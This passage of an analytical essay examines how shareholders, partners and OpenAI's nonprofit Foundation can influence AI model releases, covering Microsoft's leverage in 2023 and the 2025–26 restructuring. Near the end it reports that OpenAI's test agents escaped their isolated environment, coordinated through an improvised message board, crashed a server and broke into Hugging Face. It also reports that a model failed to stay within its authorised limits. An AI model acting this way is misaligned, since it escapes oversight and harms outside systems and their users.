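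A shareholder proposal would come too late as well. Under the long-standing federal rule, a shareholder who has held $25,000 of voting shares for a year can put a proposal on the ballot, but has to submit it about four months before the company sends out its meeting papers. The company can also leave out proposals about its ordinary business. In 2014 Trinity Wall Street, a New York church that owned Walmart shares, wanted a vote on how Walmart's board oversaw the sale of dangerous products such as guns with high-capacity magazines. A federal appeals court ruled that Walmart could exclude the proposal. Anthropic could probably exclude a demand to withdraw one model. A request for a report on how its board oversees dangerous capabilities would have a better chance, but the vote would normally be only advisory, and the founders could vote it down.

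A defeated proposal can still draw attention to a problem. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. The settlement suggests that the shareholders had identified an expensive risk, though it doesn't show that their proposals caused the settlement. The charity could use similar arguments to win over investors who care only about returns.

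The charity can also sue the directors. At a listed public benefit corporation, this requires holding $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 shares at $83. The charity would probably lose if the directors had read a serious safety assessment and had no personal conflict. It would have a better case if they had never discussed the danger. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain board records, which could show whether the directors discussed it, but a dispute over access could easily take longer than the six weeks.

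A lawsuit may have more effect after an accident. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to set up a proper system for monitoring aircraft safety before two crashes killed 346 people. The directors' insurers later paid the company $237.5 million. The threat of a similar claim gives Anthropic's directors a reason to monitor dangerous capabilities, but Boeing's shareholders sued after the crashes.

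Finally, the charity can sell its shares, unless it has signed a lock-up. A lock-up covering the first week of trading would have kept it from selling while its shares lost about $1.9 billion in value from the first day's close. Its 134 million shares equal about a seventh of the number sold in the listing, so selling them quickly might push down the price for a while. But Anthropic would lose no cash, and the release would go ahead.

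However, the charity would then have about $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. It could pay for independent tests of the model, defences against biological weapons, or a campaign for laws that apply to every developer. It could also criticise Anthropic without risking a $1.1 billion loss if the criticism lowered the share price by a tenth.

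## Microsoft and OpenAI: a partner's power without control of the board

Microsoft had no directors on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, but it had leverage because it paid for most of OpenAI's work, supplied its computing and held a licence to its technology. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the whole staff, and the board took him back within days. By contrast, a charity with 1% of Anthropic's shares has little to bargain with if it objects to a release.

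### The 2019 partnership

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so the nonprofit created a limited partnership that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control through its LLC, which acted as general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners.

OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set at 100 times the investment for the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

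Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with large purple boxes, and accepted that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. A later version advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the partnership, and only those without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules dealt with the directors' personal finances, but OpenAI still needed a great deal of outside money, and for several years most of it came from Microsoft.

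### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Many of the terms are public only because the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described them in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which redacts some details for commercial confidentiality.

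Microsoft's formal say in how OpenAI was run was small. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint one director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Its vetoes were mostly the usual ones that protect an investor's money. (Reid Hoffman did sit on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023.)

Microsoft's commercial rights were much larger. It was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits up to a reported cap of $92 billion, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cap was about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had agreed to invest. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. At first only Microsoft could sell what the partnership produced, but from 2021 OpenAI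 could sell some of it too.

OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and buy supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Much of Microsoft's investment therefore came back to Microsoft as payment for computing, which FTC staff call "circular spending".

One clause favoured the nonprofit by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence and letting OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

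The clause was less useful than it looked, because a declaration would have kept only new technology from Microsoft, which already had the earlier models. Like DeepMind's reported ethics agreement, the clause also did not apply to ordinary chatbots. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. If so, the board had much less freedom to declare AGI than its public statements suggested.

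### Five days in November 2023

At the start of November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

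On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to reverse the decision. According to press reports, some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold computing credits. The directors reportedly also asked Dario Amodei about merging Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined.

Talks about Altman's return broke down on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft.

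On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of them also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

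On Tuesday morning Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The changes took effect on 29 November. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

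### What made the board give way

Microsoft, the other investors and the staff had no legal right to overrule or remove the directors, or to call a vote on Altman's dismissal, so the board could lawfully have kept him out permanently.

The staff's threat to leave was probably the most urgent problem, because an AI developer can't do much without its researchers. Resigning would normally have cost employees their salaries and perhaps most of the value of their shares. Microsoft made the threat more credible by offering to match their pay.

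The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but that doesn't prove they signed because of it. Many admired him, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. Toner has said that staff came to believe OpenAI would collapse if Altman did not return immediately, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

Microsoft's licence made its job offers more threatening. That week Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He may have exaggerated to reassure customers, but with the licence, computing power and most of OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work without the nonprofit.

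A mission-driven board's last resort is to let the company fail. In their letter, OpenAI's staff claimed the directors had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That could make sense if the technology disappeared with the company, but in November 2023 the researchers would probably have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no vote.

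The board also depended on Microsoft for computing. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion promised in 2023, and that a significant part of it was computing credit. Shear would have needed Microsoft's goodwill even if he had kept the staff. No public evidence seems to show that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, and it had little need to because the staff were already preparing to leave.

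The CMA examined the companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft dealt mostly with Altman and other executives and had very little direct contact with the board. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave much of the credit to him, his executives and the staff. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about the new board, but these were not decisive.

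A better contract could have helped the board, for example one that ended Microsoft's licence if Microsoft hired more than a certain share of OpenAI's researchers. California law would have made it hard to stop the researchers from leaving, but they would have been less useful to Microsoft without the licence. A second computing supplier would have helped too, though OpenAI might have struggled to find one it could afford in 2019.

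### The directors' account and the company's review

Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman fostered a culture of lying and behaved in ways that amounted to psychological abuse. They concluded that companies like OpenAI could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. In a podcast interview the same month, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up fund.

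The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

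The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggested. Both sides describe a loss of trust, and neither claims the board was trying to stop a particular product. They differ over how serious Altman's conduct was and whether it threatened safety. Toner argues that a board can't supervise safety if it can't believe what the chief executive says. That is plausible even if no dangerous release was planned that week. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming. Without the full review, outsiders can't check which side describes the evidence more accurately.

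### How competition authorities measured Microsoft's influence

The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it can investigate a merger when two businesses come under common ownership or control, if they are large enough in the UK and the deal is recent enough. The Act recognises three levels of control:

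- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- A controlling interest is outright legal control.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review that. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control. Like Judge Garza in the St. David's case, the CMA examined both the contracts and how the relationship worked in practice.

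The evidence on whether Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI was mixed. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI considerably, and its hold over OpenAI's computing supply had limited the company's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence, but later described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs.

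OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop. It launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion in a funding round that brought in other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with other partners.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, though it stressed that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had formally opened the inquiry only the day before, after about 15 months of preliminary work, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA relied heavily on the January 2025 changes in its reasoning,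 so an earlier decision might have gone the other way.

The result gives a nonprofit little protection. A commercial partner can have enough influence to stop some of a developer's plans, but not enough to let the CMA act. The CMA was also concerned with competition, so it had no reason to ask whether the nonprofit could keep a dangerous model off the market.

Two similar inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships ended without an in-depth investigation. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares (CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024)). Amazon could advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. It also had a right to hear first about a possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer (CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*). The CMA said that rights to be consulted and to advise could contribute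 to material influence, but it did not decide whether Amazon had any. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either (CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024)).

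In January 2024 the FTC used its power under section 6(b) to demand information from companies and study the same three partnerships. It did not apply a test of control. Its staff listed ways the partnerships could affect competition and the AI developers' independence, but reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

Several of the FTC staff's findings bear on model releases, though confidentiality rules sometimes prevented staff from naming the companies. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Spending commitments and technical differences between clouds made it costly for developers to switch suppliers. One cloud company saw little risk in building for its partner, because it could use the machines itself or rent them to others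 if the partner ran out of money. A developer that threatens to leave such a supplier may therefore have little bargaining power, at least while computing is scarce.

### The October 2025 and April 2026 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which gave its investors another chance to bargain. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor protections to gain influence over OpenAI during the restructuring. The CMA's published decision does not identify the protection. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, other investors could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the nonprofit did not give up control by certain deadlines. The nonprofit kept control, but such a right would have made doing so much more expensive.

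Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. It received new commercial terms and about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies amended those terms on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, but without AGI | Exclusive until AGI; lasts through 2032 and includes later models | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
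| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | No longer affects OpenAI's revenue payments |
| Cloud supply | Microsoft exclusive; from January 2025, first refusal on most new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; its API (access for software developers) stays on Azure | OpenAI can sell through any cloud; its products normally reach Azure first |
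| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same share until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, The Decoder reports, but the April amendment ended those payments.

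Between these two agreements, Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the related cloud deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for declaring that it had been achieved.

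Two months later, the April amendment made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft agree. They are right about the payments, but a declaration of AGI might still affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps those rights through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first, and it is unclear whether the amendment changed this.

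### What the nonprofit can refuse Microsoft now

If the directors appointed by OpenAI's nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) think a new OpenAI model is too dangerous to release, they can keep it out of ChatGPT and refuse to sell it to other companies. None of the published terms lets Microsoft force a release.

It is much less clear whether they can keep the model from Microsoft. The October 2025 terms give Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, defined to include models meant only for internal use. A model that OpenAI holds back for safety reasons could easily fit that description. Neither company has published the full contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft could demand a copy or offer the model to its own customers. Microsoft says its rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but it doesn't say who decides what is appropriate.

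If the Foundation could renegotiate one term, a good choice would be a rule that no licensee may receive or use a model the Foundation's safety committee has blocked. Microsoft might accept this rule if it applied equally to Amazon and every other partner.

If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, the expert panel would have to agree. Even then, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. At most, the declaration might end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research a few years early.

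The directors also can't refuse to pay what OpenAI owes. If they blocked a model, OpenAI would still have to pay for the $250 billion of Azure services, but with less revenue. If the model would have brought in $10 billion a year, Microsoft would lose $2 billion a year in revenue share. But if OpenAI's other sales are large enough to reach the total cap by 2030, blocking the model would only delay some of Microsoft's payments, which gives Microsoft less reason to object. Microsoft might still lose money if its shares fell in value. Its stake is large enough for it to sue the directors, though it would probably lose the case if their decision was informed and honest.

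The directors have more freedom in future deals. They can refuse to extend the licence beyond 2032, turn down a request for a board seat, and buy additional computing elsewhere. Losing Microsoft's support would also be less dangerous than in 2023, because OpenAI has other investors and suppliers.

But a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft could still work. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI on its own. If it uses OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declares AGI, it must stay within limits on computing power, but these are far above what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. OpenAI's researchers could therefore move to Microsoft and continue with technology they already know.

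## The OpenAI Foundation: control together with shares

When OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it controlled the business but reportedly owned only about 2% of it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and now also owns shares worth roughly $275 billion. It can stop the release of a model it thinks is dangerous, though doing so could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

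### The agreements with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware, whose law governs the nonprofit, and California, where it works and holds its assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Her office spent a year on the review and hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal.

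In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. It recapitalised on 28 October, when its owners exchanged their old interests for shares in the new OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection that day, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached a similar agreement the day before. Both agreed not to oppose the deal in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these commitments in detail.

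### The Foundation's shares and its warrant

The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring. In January 2025 the press had reported that the nonprofit might get only $30 billion. In exchange for the larger stake, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. That claim could have been worth far more than the stake if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

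The Foundation's percentage stake has since fallen because OpenAI has sold new shares to other investors. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a current figure, but its funding rounds allow an estimate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and another $11 billion in November. If each valuation includes the new money, as is usual, the Foundation's percentage stake has changed as follows.

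| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's share | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about 22.1% | $276 billion |

Shares issued to staff or in acquisitions would make the true percentage somewhat lower. It would fall further if the Foundation had to supply the 5% stake that OpenAI has suggested AI companies give the US government. OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use.

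The Foundation also holds a warrant. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not published the number of shares. The Foundation's original shares have roughly doubled in value since October 2025, so the price would still have to rise nearly fivefold.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this target rewards speed when the public might need caution. How much it does so depends on when the share price has to pass the target, which OpenAI's short description doesn't make clear. If only the price in 2040 counts, holding back one model for a few months in 2026 would hardly matter. But the Foundation could easily lose the whole warrant through a decision never to sell the most capable systems.

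### What OpenAI's Class N stock controls

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, OpenAI's Class N stock. Only its holder can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- sell the company or its material assets
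- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, such as those issued in an acquisition
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The last of these rights expressly covers changes made through a merger, so a merger with a shell company could not cancel the Class N stock without the Foundation's consent. But the list does not include product releases, budgets, lobbying or the choice of chief executive. For those, the Foundation mostly has to rely on the directors it appoints.

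Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. If all shares have equal votes and the Foundation opposes the removal, the other shareholders need about 86% of the shares it doesn't own. The Foundation chooses the replacements, so investors could remove a director for being too cautious but couldn't appoint a less cautious one.

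The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the stock. The notice rule doesn't specifically mention giving up the stock, though that would presumably count as a change of control.

As a shareholder, the Foundation is not liable for OpenAI's debts. It counts as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 rules because it can choose OpenAI's whole board, so its duty of loyalty matters in deals that benefit the Foundation alone. The restructuring includes one such deal, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI's investors took their new shares on these terms, so they would probably struggle to challenge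 those terms unless the Foundation asked for something extravagant.

### Safety decisions and the mission

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against the public benefit. On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who sued them for holding back a dangerous model could not win by arguing that they had undervalued profits.

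OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The company has promised to follow the OpenAI Charter, its older statement of principles, which does cover long-term safety. The Charter's best-known promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind it.

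A director can also reach a commercial conclusion by reasoning from the mission. If a director sincerely believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, they could vote to release a risky model because its revenue will pay for the next one, without considering shareholders' interests. The mission is vague enough to support this view. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, including ones that disagree about how fast to move.

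The rule's scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it treats as safety and security matters. A decision to lobby against a safety law, for example, might fall outside the rule.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most direct power over releases belongs to a committee of its board, the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the board set out the committee's present authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published. Altman is no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

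The committee reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls develop and release models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. If the company released a blocked model anyway, the Foundation could sue under that contract or replace the company's directors.

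It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI. The California memorandum gives the committee oversight of development as well as release, but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. An order to stop training would plausibly count as a way to reduce a risk, but the company could dispute that, and outsiders can't check because they don't have the resolution or the contract.

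The committee also depends on the rest of the Foundation's board, which created it and could narrow its authority. California would get advance notice of a material change but could not veto it. Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the same regular information as its directors. This is an improvement on 2022, when directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. However, Kolter still depends on the company's staff to recognise a problem and report it.

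### Directors who serve on both boards

At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year, by 28 October 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY in July 2026. Both men joined both boards, so neither appointment met the requirement.

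On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI therefore met the deadline with about seven weeks to spare. California's wording requires a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but nobody seems to have objected to the appointment for that reason. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, calls the appointment "the bare minimum" but accepts that it met the requirement.

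That leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, on both boards. As Foundation directors, they are supposed to judge whether they serve the mission as company directors. The attorneys general responded to this conflict by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties. Training can remind directors which duty applies, but it can't make them independent judges of their own decisions.

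Overlapping boards have an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn about its plans early and can object there before the Foundation has to use its formal powers. A completely separate board might know as little as the one that dismissed Altman. However, Kolter and Christiano can both attend the company's board meetings without a vote, so the Foundation could get much of the same information from directors who are not responsible for the company's profits. If such directors made up a majority of the Foundation's board, its power to dismiss the company's board would be much more credible.

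Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was a little too strong even then, since the old board had dismissed Altman, although he returned five days later.

### What a blocked release could cost the Foundation

If blocking an important model lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $27.6 billion at the November valuation. That is more than the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health and on making society more resilient to AI, and more than 27 times the $1 billion it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Before the restructuring, OpenAI's chair presented the link between the company's growth and the nonprofit's resources as an advantage (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on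 OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*), but the link also creates a conflict of interest for a committee deciding on a release.

But the Foundation could afford the loss. It would still have about $248 billion, enough to pay for its $25 billion programme nearly ten times over. In the November round, OpenAI accepted a valuation 11% below the $1.4 trillion it had wanted, because AI shares were falling generally. This left the Foundation's holding worth about $33 billion less than at the higher price, with no apparent effect on its grants.

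The other shareholders might be a bigger problem. In the same 10% fall, employees and investors would lose about $97 billion. Employees can threaten to leave and investors can threaten to withhold money, and the Foundation's directors know that such threats worked in November 2023. But a release that caused a disaster might cost everyone much more than 10%, so the Foundation's financial interest doesn't always favour going ahead.

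### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had delayed a model in many other cases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that nobody has published details of when or why the committee acted.

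The most serious known test came soon afterwards, in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face that weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

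A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the models had not yet been released. The committee could perhaps have required better monitoring if it had known about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation.

| Event in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What is public about the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases before mid-May | Delayed several | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay and other delays caused by questions |
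| Hugging Face break-in, July | Disclosed its role on 21 July and investigated | It was to oversee the investigation; whether it knew of the earlier warnings is unknown |
| Training pauses, August | Paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August | No known account of its part |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September | Released it after rating its hacking abilities as critical, the highest risk level | It reportedly had the final say, but no decision or reasons are public |
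| Second pause, September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | No known account of its part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Shelved the release planned for October | No known account of its part |

According to a TechCrunch report, published in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. If so, it presumably approved Astra's release. By the time of the report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety. So outsiders don't know whether the committee set conditions for the release or whether any member voted against it.

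The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

OpenAI clearly gave something up in these months. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay in which OpenAI wrote that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a cautious chief executive could have ordered every one of these steps without the committee. Kolter's two formal delays are better evidence than the larger pauses of whether the Foundation can restrain an unwilling company, though OpenAI seems to have accepted those delays willingly too.

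### The September assessment and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments in early September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more for which there was little public information. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the rule that directors consider only the mission, the company's duty to give the Foundation resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

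The group's case on the first of these is rather weak. It argues that the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on whether the company puts safety first. But the rule applies to what directors consider when they make decisions, and staff who misjudged a technical problem made most of the known mistakes. No public evidence shows that directors traded safety for profit, and finding out would require the minutes of their meetings.

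The criticism about resources is stronger. The committee has no publicly known staff of its own, so a few part-time directors may be supervising a very complicated company. The Foundation can ask the company for people and tools free of charge, and the Foundation's own board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors have probably not pressed hard enough for more.

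The group also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not revised the policy since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but some of the stricter promises, such as stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level of risk, appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

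OpenAI does not seem to have answered the assessment point by point, but it had already said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the Preparedness Framework. A few days after the assessment, it appointed Christiano, which supplied the missing director and added an expert to the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the time that Christiano's experience would strengthen the board's oversight.

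At the Musk trial, though, Taylor had testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". His critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think the Foundation supervises the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the Foundation doesn't run experiments. The description is still odd, because the Foundation has a committee that can stop the company from releasing its products.

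In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He very roughly estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make that easier by publishing the committee's contract and a short record of its decisions, with security details removed.

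### Who can enforce the terms

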